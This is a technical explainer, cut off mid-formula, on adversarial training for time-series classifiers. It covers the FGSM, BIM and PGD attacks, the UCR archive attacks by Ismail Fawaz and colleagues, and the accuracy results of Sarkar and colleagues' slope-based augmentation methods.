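# Training on gradient-built adversarial samples: input-gradient and output-gradient methods, robustness and clean accuracy

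## Gradients, attacks and the two accuracies

Training on adversarial samples is a machine learning technique for making a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, harder to fool. An adversarial sample is an input with a small alteration chosen to make the classifier mislabel it. In a well-known example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda causes a neural network to label it a gibbon. Classifiers of time series, such as readings from a heart monitor or motion sensor, have the same weakness. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), two groups independently found in 2013 that gradients give an effective way to compute such alterations for neural networks. The natural countermeasure is to add altered copies of the training examples, with their correct labels, to the training data.

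A gradient is a list of derivatives, and several gradients could be used to choose how to alter a sample. Sarkar, Raj and Iyengar (2019), in *ODE guided Neural Data Augmentation Techniques for Time Series Data*, compared some of them on time-series classifiers and reported large gains in accuracy under attack with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary data. The definitions need care because the paper's names for the gradients conflict with those in most other papers and part of its reasoning depends on a minus sign.

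### From class scores to a loss

Write z = (z₁, …, zₙ) for an input. In a time series these are readings in order of time; in an image they are pixel values. A neural network turns z into one score sₖ for each class k (the literature often calls these scores logits), and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

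How wrong the network is on an example is usually measured with the cross-entropy loss. When each example has a single correct class, this loss reduces to L = −log p, where p (without a subscript) is the probability the network assigns to that class. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts z to raise it.

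### Three derivatives and their names

The loss gradient ∇L has one entry ∂L/∂zᵢ for each input value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. An output gradient replaces the loss with one of the classifier's outputs, so a network has many output gradients for a single input. The output may be a class score or a class probability.

The series slope, dz/dt, is the rate at which the readings change over time. It depends only on the data, so computing it requires no classifier. It has one entry per time point, as the loss gradient of a series does, so it fits in the same place in a formula.

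In most work on robustness, "input gradient" means the loss gradient. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the term this way in describing a training penalty on large loss gradients, an idea that goes back to Drucker and Le Cun in 1992. Researchers who use gradients to explain a network's decisions often mean the gradient of a class score instead. Srinivas and Fleuret start from that usage in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), then distinguish "logit-gradients" from "loss-gradients". *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) uses the clumsy but unambiguous term "loss-input gradient".

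Sarkar and colleagues use "input gradient" to mean the slope of the series, so their input-gradient method uses no information about the classifier. Readers who know the image literature will expect an input gradient to depend on the classifier.

### How the loss gradient and the output gradient are related

For cross-entropy, the loss gradient and the gradient of the true class's probability carry almost the same information. Since L = −log p, the chain rule gives, for every input value,

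∂L/∂zᵢ = −(1/p) · ∂p/∂zᵢ

Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive this in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. The factor 1/p is positive and the same for every i, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Moving the input along the sign of ∂p/∂z makes the true class more probable, which helps the classifier. The output-gradient method of the 2019 study moves the input along the sign of an output's derivative, so the choice of output matters a good deal.

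No such simple relation holds for the score of the true class. The derivative of the loss with respect to a score is the class's probability minus its label, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows. With tₖ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the chain rule then gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ) · ∂sₖ/∂zᵢ

and every class's score enters the sum. Suppose there are two classes, and raising one reading lifts the true class's score at a rate of 1 but its rival's at a rate of 3. The true class's score goes up while its probability goes down and the loss rises. Srinivas and Fleuret make the point in general: one can add any function of the input to all the scores at once, which changes the score gradients arbitrarily and leaves the loss and its gradient exactly as they were.

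Lerma and Lucas note that the gradients of the output probabilities tend to vanish when the network's outputs are close to saturation, meaning one class has nearly all the probability. A method that uses only the gradients' signs can still work until the computer rounds the tiny values to zero.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

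z′ = z + ε · sign(∇L)

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any one input value may change.

Throwing away the sizes of the gradient's entries looks wasteful, but under this kind of budget it is the right thing to do. Let g stand for the loss gradient and η for the change to the input. For a small change the loss is roughly linear:

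L(z + η) ≈ L(z) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The budget limits each ηᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can maximise each term gᵢηᵢ independently. The largest possible value of gᵢηᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, reached when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this for every i gives η = ε · sign(g) and raises the linearised loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). If the budget instead limited the Euclidean length of η, the best step would be proportional to g.

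The size of that rise explains why invisible changes can be enough to cause an error. If the input has n values and the entries of g have average size m, the loss rises by about εmn, so it rises more for larger inputs even though no single value moves by more than ε. Changes with random signs do not have this effect, because the positive and negative terms cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same argument to a linear model's weights to explain why linear models have adversarial examples. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, FGSM raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

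### A worked step on four readings

In this example with invented numbers, a classifier assigns a series of four readings, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, spaced one time unit apart, to class A or class B. The true class is A. The score of A minus the score of B is 2z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − 0.5z₄, where z₁ to z₄ are the readings in order, so the difference is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.6. With two classes, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)) = 0.646, so the classifier correctly answers A, with a loss of 0.437.

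| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reading | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Gradient of A's probability | 0.458 | −0.229 | 0.229 | −0.114 |
| Loss gradient | −0.709 | 0.354 | −0.354 | 0.177 |
| FGSM step, ε = 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Reading after the step | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Series slope | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

Dividing the gradient of A's probability by −0.646 gives the loss gradient, consistent with the identity. After the FGSM step, the score difference is −0.3, the probability of A is 0.426, and the classifier answers B. The loss is now 0.854, higher than the linear approximation of 0.756 because the true loss curves upwards. The step is still in the worst possible direction within the budget, because this classifier is a logistic regression and, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, FGSM is exact for logistic regression.

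A step of the same size along the sign of the output gradient instead makes the example easier, raising A's probability to 0.818 and cutting the loss to 0.201.

The slopes in the table come from differences between neighbouring readings. Their signs (plus, plus, minus, minus) match those of the loss gradient at the two middle points but not at the ends. A step of 0.2 along these signs takes A's probability to 0.668, which slightly helps the classifier here, though the same step would hurt it with other weights.

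### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

Real networks are not linear, and the loss gradient at the original input may be a poor guide to the loss at a distance of ε. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) proposed in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, deals with this by recomputing the gradient as it goes:

1. Set the current point v to the original input z.
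2. Compute the loss gradient at v and replace v by v + α · sign(∇L(v)), where the step size α is smaller than ε.
3. Clip each value of v so that it lies between zᵢ − ε and zᵢ + ε, and within the valid range of the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Kurakin and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255, set α to 1 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, or 10 steps when ε = 8. They tested the attacks on Inception v3, an image network, with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at ε = 2, the smallest budget they tried, but accuracy fell little further until ε passed 32. BIM was stronger than FGSM for budgets below 48.

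The version of projected gradient descent (PGD) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the same loop but starts v at a random point within ε of z. The third step is the projection, which returns v to the allowed region. When the limit applies to each value separately, projecting is the same as clipping. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula, with the random start and a new gradient computed at each iterate.

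The random start also lets an attacker run PGD several times on one input and keep whichever result fools the classifier. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better. Their evidence is limited to their own networks and doesn't prove the conjecture, but PGD has since become a standard test.

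### Making the samples once or continually

Any of these attacks can supply training data, and so can a formula based on the slope of the series. When to make the samples is a separate choice. In fixed augmentation, one makes the altered copies once, adds them to the training set, and then trains as usual. Sarkar and colleagues describe their procedure in this order.

In adversarial training the samples keep changing. For each batch of examples the procedure attacks the network with its current weights, updates the weights on the altered batch with the correct labels, and then attacks the updated network to make the next batch. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, giving equal weight to the loss on the clean examples and the loss on the altered ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single problem:

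minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, z + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ]

where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and the theorem that would justify this way of updating the weights assumes a smoother function than these networks compute. Even so, the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during their training runs.

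The timing matters because the loss gradient depends on the weights. A copy that was hard for the old weights may be no harder than random noise for the new ones, and fixed augmentation cannot replace it. Adversarial training does replace it, but with the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used on colour images, every weight update needs seven additional gradient computations. NIST lists this extra computation as a drawback, and notes that accuracy on clean data usually falls too. The distinction matters little for samples built from the series slope, since the slope does not depend on the weights.

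### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a classifier labels correctly. (The tables in the 2019 study label this column "True".) Attacked accuracy is the share it labels correctly after an attack has altered them, and the figure means little without the name of the attack and its budget. Both are necessary because a classifier that gives every input the same label is immune to all attacks but useless, and only its clean accuracy would show this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes reporting clean accuracy in its checklist for avoiding common severe flaws.

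Some papers instead report an attack success rate, whose denominator needs checking. A classifier with 80% clean accuracy and 20% attacked accuracy has an 80% error rate under attack, but a quarter of those errors may have existed before the attack. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exclude such errors by counting only inputs that every system under comparison labels correctly before the attack. If we count only the inputs that the classifier in this example first labels correctly, and the attack corrects none of the old errors, its success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

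Attacked accuracy also depends on which model supplied the gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model and uses it to compute the alterations. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes them on another model, often a substitute trained for the purpose, and applies the altered samples to the target. Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy under both attacks on one adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

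| Attack | Model that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A second network trained the same way | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

Seven steps of PGD lowered this network's accuracy by 37 percentage points when the attack used the network's own gradients, but by barely one point when it used gradients from the ordinarily trained copy. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains that a transferred attack works to the extent that the two models resemble each other. Defensive training makes them differ, so a defended model can do well on samples made against its undefended predecessor and still have many adversarial examples of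 its own. The same paper says that defences are commonly tested by transferring samples from the original model to the defended one.

White-box attacks occasionally do less damage than transferred ones. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues kept 82.1% accuracy against FGSM samples computed from its own gradients and 80.4% against samples from the original, undefended network. The gap is small, but an attacker with full knowledge of the network should do at least as much damage, since they could also use the transferred samples. When this happens, the white-box attack is probably weak, perhaps because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although the model can still be fooled.

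## The attacked time series used as test data

Sarkar and colleagues took their baseline figures and attacked test data from *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), in which Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues attacked an undefended network on 85 datasets and published the altered series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues knew of only one earlier attack on time-series classifiers, which targeted a nearest-neighbour method on one simulated dataset. In their food fraud example, a slight change to a spectrograph reading of Robusta coffee beans makes the network classify them as Arabica, which is more expensive.

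### The UCR archive

The 85 datasets make up the 2015 edition of the University of California, Riverside (UCR) archive. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes how the archive grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 45, then 85 in 2015, and later 128. Eamonn Keogh, one of its founders, writes in the guide to the 2015 edition (Chen, Keogh and colleagues, *UCR Time Series Classification Archive*) that the archive grew out of his frustration with papers that reported error rates on a single dataset and implied that the results would generalise. Each dataset has a fixed training file and a fixed test file, so results from different papers are comparable.

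According to *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (2016), the datasets have 2 to 60 classes, training sets of 16 to 8,926 series, and series of 24 to 2,709 readings. Many of the series are not ordered by time. Food spectra are ordered by wavelength, and a large group of datasets consists of outlines traced from images, ordered by position along the outline. The slope of an outline series is the change from one point on the outline to the next.

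The series in this edition are z-normalised, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perturbation budget of 0.1 is therefore a tenth of a standard deviation, whatever the series originally measured. Sarkar and colleagues put the full range of values in their datasets at close to 6 units, so 0.1 is about a sixtieth of the range.

### The network and the attack settings

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked a residual network, or ResNet, a design in which shortcuts carry a block's input past its layers and add it to the block's output. They chose it for what they call its robustness and for its use in critical fields such as malware detection. In their earlier tests on the archive, its results did not differ significantly from those of the best known method, an ensemble of 35 classifiers. The network works as follows:

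1. Nine convolutional layers, in three blocks of three, slide short filters along the series. The filters in each block span 8, 5 and 3 positions, and the blocks have 64, 128 and 128 filters per layer.
2. A pooling layer averages each of the last 128 filters' outputs over the whole series, leaving 128 numbers.
3. A softmax layer turns those numbers into class probabilities.

They trained one network per dataset for 1,500 passes through the unaltered training series. Then they attacked each network with FGSM and BIM, using its own gradients and ε = 0.1. They chose this ε by rule of thumb, following the image literature, and left BIM's other settings at the defaults of Cleverhans, a software library of attacks. They altered only the test series.

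The attacks on the test series computed each gradient from the loss on the label the network predicted, not the true label, so they pushed each series away from that prediction. This is the same as attacking with the true label when the prediction is correct, but the attack can also make a wrong prediction correct.

This affects results on datasets with two classes, where changing a wrong prediction makes it correct. If an attack flips every prediction, attacked accuracy equals 100% minus clean accuracy. The results for BIM match this on three datasets, where the network's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 15.0% on BeetleFly, from 87.2% to 12.8% on Yoga and from 80.0% to 20.0% on Ham, a dataset of Spanish and French cured hams. An attacker who left the misclassified series alone would have reduced all three accuracies to zero, so the published figures slightly understate how badly the undefended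 networks do.

The predicted labels also help explain why the attacks raised accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction, the only dataset where this happened. With only 16 training series, the network had overfitted and classified just 30.1% of the unaltered test series correctly. FGSM raised accuracy to 46.7% and BIM to 34.6%.

### Average damage

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report that FGSM reduced accuracy by an average of 43.2 percentage points and BIM by 56.89. Their code repository lists the accuracy on every dataset, and Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, reproduces the list in its entry *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*. Averaging the columns gives a clean accuracy of 83.2%, an FGSM accuracy of 40.0% and a BIM accuracy of 27.3%. The fall under BIM is 55.89 points, so the paper's 56.89 is probably a one-digit error. Ismail Fawaz repeated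 the figure in his thesis, *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020).

BIM left the network less accurate than FGSM did on 77 of the 85 datasets. On FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings used to diagnose a fault, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget ε. As ε grew, BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero, but FGSM failed to fool the network at the larger values. The researchers attribute FGSM's failure to its single step, which moves every reading by ε whether or not a move that large helps the attack.

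### The eight datasets in the augmentation study

Sarkar and colleagues used eight of the 85 datasets.

| Dataset | What one series records | Length | Classes | Training series | Test series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CricketX | Wrist acceleration along one axis during a cricket umpire's signal | 300 | 12 | 390 | 390 |
| CricketZ | The same, along another axis | 300 | 12 | 390 | 390 |
| 50Words | Outline of a handwritten word | 270 | 50 | 450 | 455 |
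| UWaveGestureLibrary X | Acceleration along one axis during a simple hand gesture | 315 | 8 | 896 | 3,582 |
| UWaveGestureLibrary Y | The same, along another axis | 315 | 8 | 896 | 3,582 |
| InsectWingbeatSound | Sound of a flying insect's wings | 256 | 11 | 220 | 1,980 |
| Adiac | Outline of a diatom, a single-celled alga | 176 | 37 | 390 | 391 |
| TwoLeadECG | A heartbeat recorded through one of two electrodes | 82 | 2 | 23 | 1,139 |

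*Closed-Form Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Alignment* (2022) lists the sizes of several of these datasets, and *AdaFSNet* (2024) those of 50Words.

According to UCR Archive's *CricketZ* (2018), the cricket data come from actors who made twelve signals, including "No Ball", "Six" and "TV Replay", while wearing a wristband with accelerometers. The insect data include male and female mosquitoes of several species and two kinds of fly. The classes in TwoLeadECG are the two electrodes that produced the signals, not healthy and diseased hearts.

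The eight datasets represent six collections of data, because the two cricket datasets share a source, as do the two gesture datasets. The test sets also differ in size, so classifying one more series correctly raises accuracy by 0.26 percentage points on CricketX but by only 0.03 on UWaveGestureLibrary X.

The undefended ResNet had the following accuracies, which Sarkar and colleagues reproduce as their baseline:

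| Dataset | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | BIM, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CricketX | 79.0% | 35.4% | 20.8% |
| CricketZ | 81.5% | 27.7% | 16.2% |
| 50Words | 73.2% | 17.1% | 8.8% |
| UWaveGestureLibrary X | 78.0% | 32.1% | 11.1% |
| UWaveGestureLibrary Y | 66.7% | 27.7% | 14.9% |
| InsectWingbeatSound | 50.6% | 17.7% | 15.7% |
| Adiac | 83.1% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| TwoLeadECG | 100.0% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
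| *Average of these eight* | 76.5% | 20.8% | 11.2% |
| *Average of all 85* | 83.2% | 40.0% | 27.3% |

The attacks did more damage on these eight datasets than on the archive as a whole. After BIM, the network's average accuracy was 11.2% on the eight and 27.3% on all 85. A defence tested on the eight therefore has more lost accuracy to recover than on a typical dataset, and an average gain on them does not carry over to the rest of the archive. The archive's guide strongly advises authors to publish results on all the datasets, to avoid cherry-picking.

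How low an accuracy is relative to chance depends on the number of classes. Random guessing among Adiac's 37 classes would score about 2.7%, so FGSM reduced the network to roughly chance level. On TwoLeadECG, which has two classes, random guessing would score about 50%, but the network under BIM scored 0.4%, or about five series out of 1,139. The network could still tell the two classes apart, but the attack had reversed nearly every answer.

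### Why some datasets resist

Some networks barely suffered, although nobody had defended them. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues looked at the hardest datasets to attack and found two patterns.

Three of the six datasets that were hardest to attack are simulated, and they make up half of the simulated datasets in the archive. Under BIM, the network kept 96.7% accuracy on Two_Patterns, 94.0% on synthetic_control and 84.8% on CBF, down from clean accuracies of 99% or 100%. The authors tentatively suggest that people designed these series so that the classes look different to humans, and that a change too small to notice is therefore too small to alter the class. None of the eight datasets in the augmentation study is simulated.

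The other pattern involved series length. ItalyPowerDemand, in which the task is to tell winter from summer using electricity demand, has the shortest series in the archive, with 24 readings. It was the second-hardest dataset to attack, with accuracy falling only from 95.9% to 92.5% under FGSM and 91.6% under BIM. The proposed explanation is that an attacker with fewer readings to change can add less perturbation in total. In the example series plotted, the attacks needed a budget of at least 0.3 to fool the network, so resistance at 0.1 does not mean the network is safe from somewhat larger changes.

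The linear estimate of FGSM's effect grows with the number of readings, which agrees with the argument from length, but the pooling layer in this ResNet roughly cancels that growth for series much longer than 40 readings. Each reading can affect the filters' final outputs at no more than 40 positions, and the pooling layer then divides the sum of the outputs by the length of the series. Doubling the length therefore gives the attacker twice as many readings to change but about halves the effect of each on the class scores.

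Series length is a poor guide to how the attacks affected the eight datasets used later. TwoLeadECG and Adiac have the shortest series of the eight, and the network's accuracy fell almost to zero on both. Under FGSM, the network kept its highest accuracy on CricketX and UWaveGestureLibrary X, whose series have 300 and 315 readings. Elsewhere in the archive, MiddlePhalanxOutlineCorrect has two classes and series of only 80 readings. BIM reduced the network's accuracy on it from 80.5% to 19.5%, which is the accuracy that would result from flipping every prediction.

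A better predictor would be the distance a series must move to cross into another class, relative to the distance the budget allows. On Adiac the network has to separate 37 kinds of diatom by their outlines, so it probably relies on small differences that a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation can imitate. TwoLeadECG is harder to explain because it has only two classes and the network classified every unaltered series correctly. With only 23 training series, the network may have relied on fragile details, but it resisted the attacks well on CBF, which has only 30. Perfect clean accuracy did not guarantee robustness. The network also classified every unaltered series in Two_Patterns correctly, but it lost 3.3 points there under BIM, compared with 99.6 on TwoLeadECG.

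These differences complicate comparing gains across datasets. A 20-point rise on Adiac starts from a network that gets almost nothing right under attack, while on CricketX it starts from one that still classifies a fifth to a third of the altered series correctly. Each result after training therefore has to be reported with the baseline for its dataset.

### What the authors published

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues released their code, the results for every dataset, the trained ResNets they attacked, and an altered version of each test set. They intended others to test their own classifiers on the altered series, and called this a first step towards finding vulnerable models and making them more robust. They also called retraining on adversarial examples one of the most straightforward defences, but did not try it.

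An altered test set is a fixed file, so anyone can measure a new classifier's accuracy on it without computing gradients. This is a transferred attack, because the alterations were computed from the gradients of the original ResNet. The same series also mislead a second, undefended network, though less severely. A white-box attack requires the new classifier's own gradients, which the released code can compute for any model saved in the format it reads.

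## Samples built from the slope of the series

Sarkar and colleagues trained classifiers on several kinds of altered samples and tested these classifiers on the published altered series. Two of their methods, In-Clamp-Grad and In-Sign-Grad, build the training samples from the training series alone. They move each reading by at most 0.33, up where the series is rising and down where it is falling. Neither needs a trained classifier, so the first version of the paper calls them black-box.

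### Estimating the slope with a differential equation

The simplest estimate of a slope is the difference between neighbouring readings, but differences exaggerate noise. For example, a smooth wave that completes three cycles in 300 readings, with a standard deviation of 1 like the series in the UCR archive, has a slope of at most 0.09 per reading. If each reading also carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a slope estimated from the readings on either side has an error of about 0.07, nearly as large as the steepest true slope.

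Sarkar and colleagues instead fit a small neural network to the series as a differential equation:

dz/dt = f(z, t)

The network f has two hidden layers of 25 units each. It takes the current value of the series and the time, and outputs the slope. Researchers call this kind of model a neural ordinary differential equation. Time has to be an input because, if the slope of a single quantity depended only on its current value, the quantity could never switch between rising and falling, so it could not follow a wave.

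The network starts with random weights, so its first slopes are wrong. Fitting it works like this:

1. A standard numerical solver starts at the first reading, evaluates f there, and moves the value a short way along the resulting slope. It repeats this until it has a value for every time point.
2. The mean squared error measures how far these values are from the actual readings.
3. An optimiser called Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0003, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the solver runs again.
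4. Once the fit is good enough, evaluating f at each time point gives the slope there.

This step does not use the class labels. The slopes are smoother when the network fits the data loosely, but a loose fit removes some real detail along with the noise. A very close fit reproduces both.

### From slopes to training samples

In-Clamp-Grad adds the slope to the series after limiting it to the range from −β to β, with β = 0.33:

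z′ᵢ = zᵢ + clamp(dzᵢ/dt, −β, β)

In-Sign-Grad keeps only the direction of the slope and chooses the size of the step at random:

z′ᵢ = zᵢ + ε · sign(dzᵢ/dt), with ε between 0 and 0.33

The second formula has the same form as FGSM but uses the slope of the series instead of the loss gradient. Both methods are fixed augmentation, and each altered series keeps the label of the original.

This example applies both formulas to seven invented readings that start flat, rise to a peak, then begin to fall. For simplicity, it takes the slopes from differences between neighbouring readings instead of from a fitted network, and it uses a single draw of ε = 0.2 for the whole series.

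| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reading | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Slope | 0.020 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.255 | 0.545 | 0.100 | −0.400 |
| Clamped slope | 0.020 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.255 | 0.330 | 0.100 | −0.330 |
| In-Clamp-Grad sample | 0.020 | 0.015 | −0.015 | 0.265 | 0.830 | 1.200 | 0.370 |
| In-Sign-Grad step | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
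| In-Sign-Grad sample | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.50 |

The two samples differ most at the flat start of the series. In-Clamp-Grad changes the first three readings by 0.02 or less. In-Sign-Grad changes them by 0.2, as much as it changes the steepest part. This creates a drop of 0.38 between the first two readings, which were almost equal before.

Since the readings have a standard deviation of 1, the largest step is a third of a standard deviation, more than three times the budget of 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues gave their attacks. The larger step doesn't make the samples harder to classify than the attacked series, because the signs of the slope match those of the loss gradient at some points but not at others, so the steps' effects on the loss largely cancel. The classifier may already label most of these samples correctly.

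### The unit of time

A slope is a change per unit of time, but Sarkar and colleagues do not state the unit. The choice of unit greatly affects In-Clamp-Grad but not In-Sign-Grad, because changing the unit never changes the sign of a slope.

For the earlier smooth wave with three cycles in 300 readings, the slope is at most 0.09 if the time unit is the gap between two readings. The clamp then never operates, and the altered series is barely distinguishable from the original. If the unit is the length of the whole series, every slope is about 300 times larger, up to 27, and more than 99% of the readings hit the limit and move by exactly 0.33. In-Clamp-Grad is then almost the same as In-Sign-Grad, but with a step fixed at the maximum size instead of a random one.

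Anyone repeating the experiment would have to settle this first. It also limits what one can conclude from comparing the two methods, because one might take small steps and the other large ones, or both might take large steps that differ only slightly in size.

### Results on the eight datasets

Both methods raised accuracy on the attacked series for every dataset. The table gives the accuracy after training with each method.

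| Dataset | In-Clamp-Grad: clean | FGSM | BIM | In-Sign-Grad: clean | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CricketX | 79.7% | 44.4% | 31.3% | 79.5% | 48.0% | 38.7% |
| CricketZ | 82.3% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 82.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |
| 50Words | 74.7% | 38.5% | 29.2% | 74.3% | 33.2% | 16.7% |
| UWaveGestureLibrary X | 78.0% | 46.2% | 21.1% | 78.3% | 46.8% | 20.9% |
| UWaveGestureLibrary Y | 67.0% | 35.3% | 18.3% | 67.0% | 36.2% | 17.6% |
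| InsectWingbeatSound | 50.8% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 49.3% | 27.3% | 23.2% |
| Adiac | 83.4% | 6.4% | 3.8% | 82.1% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| TwoLeadECG | 100.0% | 13.6% | 6.9% | 100.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| *Average* | 77.0% | 31.3% | 20.3% | 76.6% | 31.9% | 20.6% |

On average the two methods are almost equal. Under FGSM they raised accuracy from the undefended network's 20.8% to between 31% and 32%, recovering about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the attack. Under BIM they raised it from 11.2% to between 20% and 21%, recovering about a seventh of the loss. These gains are modest and apply only to transferred attacks.

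A few datasets show larger differences than the averages do. In-Clamp-Grad was clearly better on 50Words, which contains the outlines of handwritten words. Its accuracy under BIM was 29.2% against 16.7%, or 133 test series against 76. That gap is about four and a half times the standard error expected for a test set of this size, if the two classifiers' mistakes were independent. In-Sign-Grad was better on both cricket datasets, by 7.4 points under BIM on CricketX and 4.9 on CricketZ. By the same rough calculation, those gaps are about 2.2 and 1.5 standard errors. The two cricket results support each other somewhat, but less than independent results would, because the datasets share a source.

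On the other datasets, the methods differed by at most 1.5 points under either attack. The near-ties on the two gesture datasets are informative because their test sets are the largest of the eight. On UWaveGestureLibrary X, the classifiers' scores under BIM differed by seven of the 3,582 test series.

Accuracy on Adiac barely improved with either method. After FGSM, the undefended network classified 12 of the 391 series correctly, and the retrained classifiers got 25 and 24 right. After BIM, the count rose from 6 to 15 with In-Clamp-Grad and 19 with In-Sign-Grad. Random guessing among the 37 classes would get about 11 right. Accuracy on TwoLeadECG rose a little more, but the retrained classifiers still misclassified more than 92% of the series after BIM, even though the task has only two classes.

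Sarkar and colleagues argue that no slope-based method was likely to be best on every dataset, because these methods depend on the input signal and use no information about the classifier. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a given method does best on a given dataset, or why both methods failed on Adiac. It would also fit almost any pattern of results, including one produced by chance.

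### Discretising the samples

The first version of the paper, from October 2019, also reports an experiment in which the researchers discretised the slope-built samples, replacing continuous values with a limited set of levels. This raised average accuracy under BIM to 25.4% for In-Clamp-Grad and 23.7% for In-Sign-Grad. More than half of each method's improvement came from TwoLeadECG, where accuracy rose from 6.9% to 29.1% with In-Clamp-Grad and from 7.6% to 21.6% with In-Sign-Grad. Accuracy on Adiac again barely rose.

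With clamped slopes, clean accuracy on Adiac fell from 83.4% to 79.3%, or 16 fewer series classified correctly, while correct answers rose by three under FGSM and one under BIM. This result is an exception to the researchers' statement that discretisation changed clean accuracy minimally or not at all.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Without discretisation, accuracy on unaltered data fell little, if at all. In-Clamp-Grad did not lower it noticeably on any dataset and raised the average by about half a point. In-Sign-Grad left the average almost unchanged, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on InsectWingbeatSound (about 26 of 1,980 series) and by 1.0 on Adiac (about 4 of 391).

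In-Sign-Grad's losses are about what one might see after retraining the undefended network with a new random seed. The code repository *dl 4 tsc*, which Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published with an earlier review of time-series classifiers, lists the accuracy of the same ResNet design over ten training runs that differ in their random starting weights. The standard deviation between runs is 0.9 points on InsectWingbeatSound and 0.6 on Adiac. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large, or 1.3 and 0.8 points.

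The gains in clean accuracy may also reflect random variation between runs. Accuracy on 50Words rose by 1.5 points with In-Clamp-Grad and 1.1 with In-Sign-Grad, but the ten undefended runs on that dataset have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The study reports a single accuracy for each dataset and method, with no measure of spread, so its results can rule out a large loss of clean accuracy but not a loss of about one point. The 4.1-point loss on Adiac after discretisation is much harder to attribute to the random seed.

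On InsectWingbeatSound, the choice of network matters far more than the choice of augmentation. In the repository's results, a multilayer network without convolutions averages 60.7%, ten points above the ResNet.

### Adding the slope as a shift in time

One explanation that the study doesn't offer follows from the formula for In-Clamp-Grad. For a small time τ,

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τ · dz/dt

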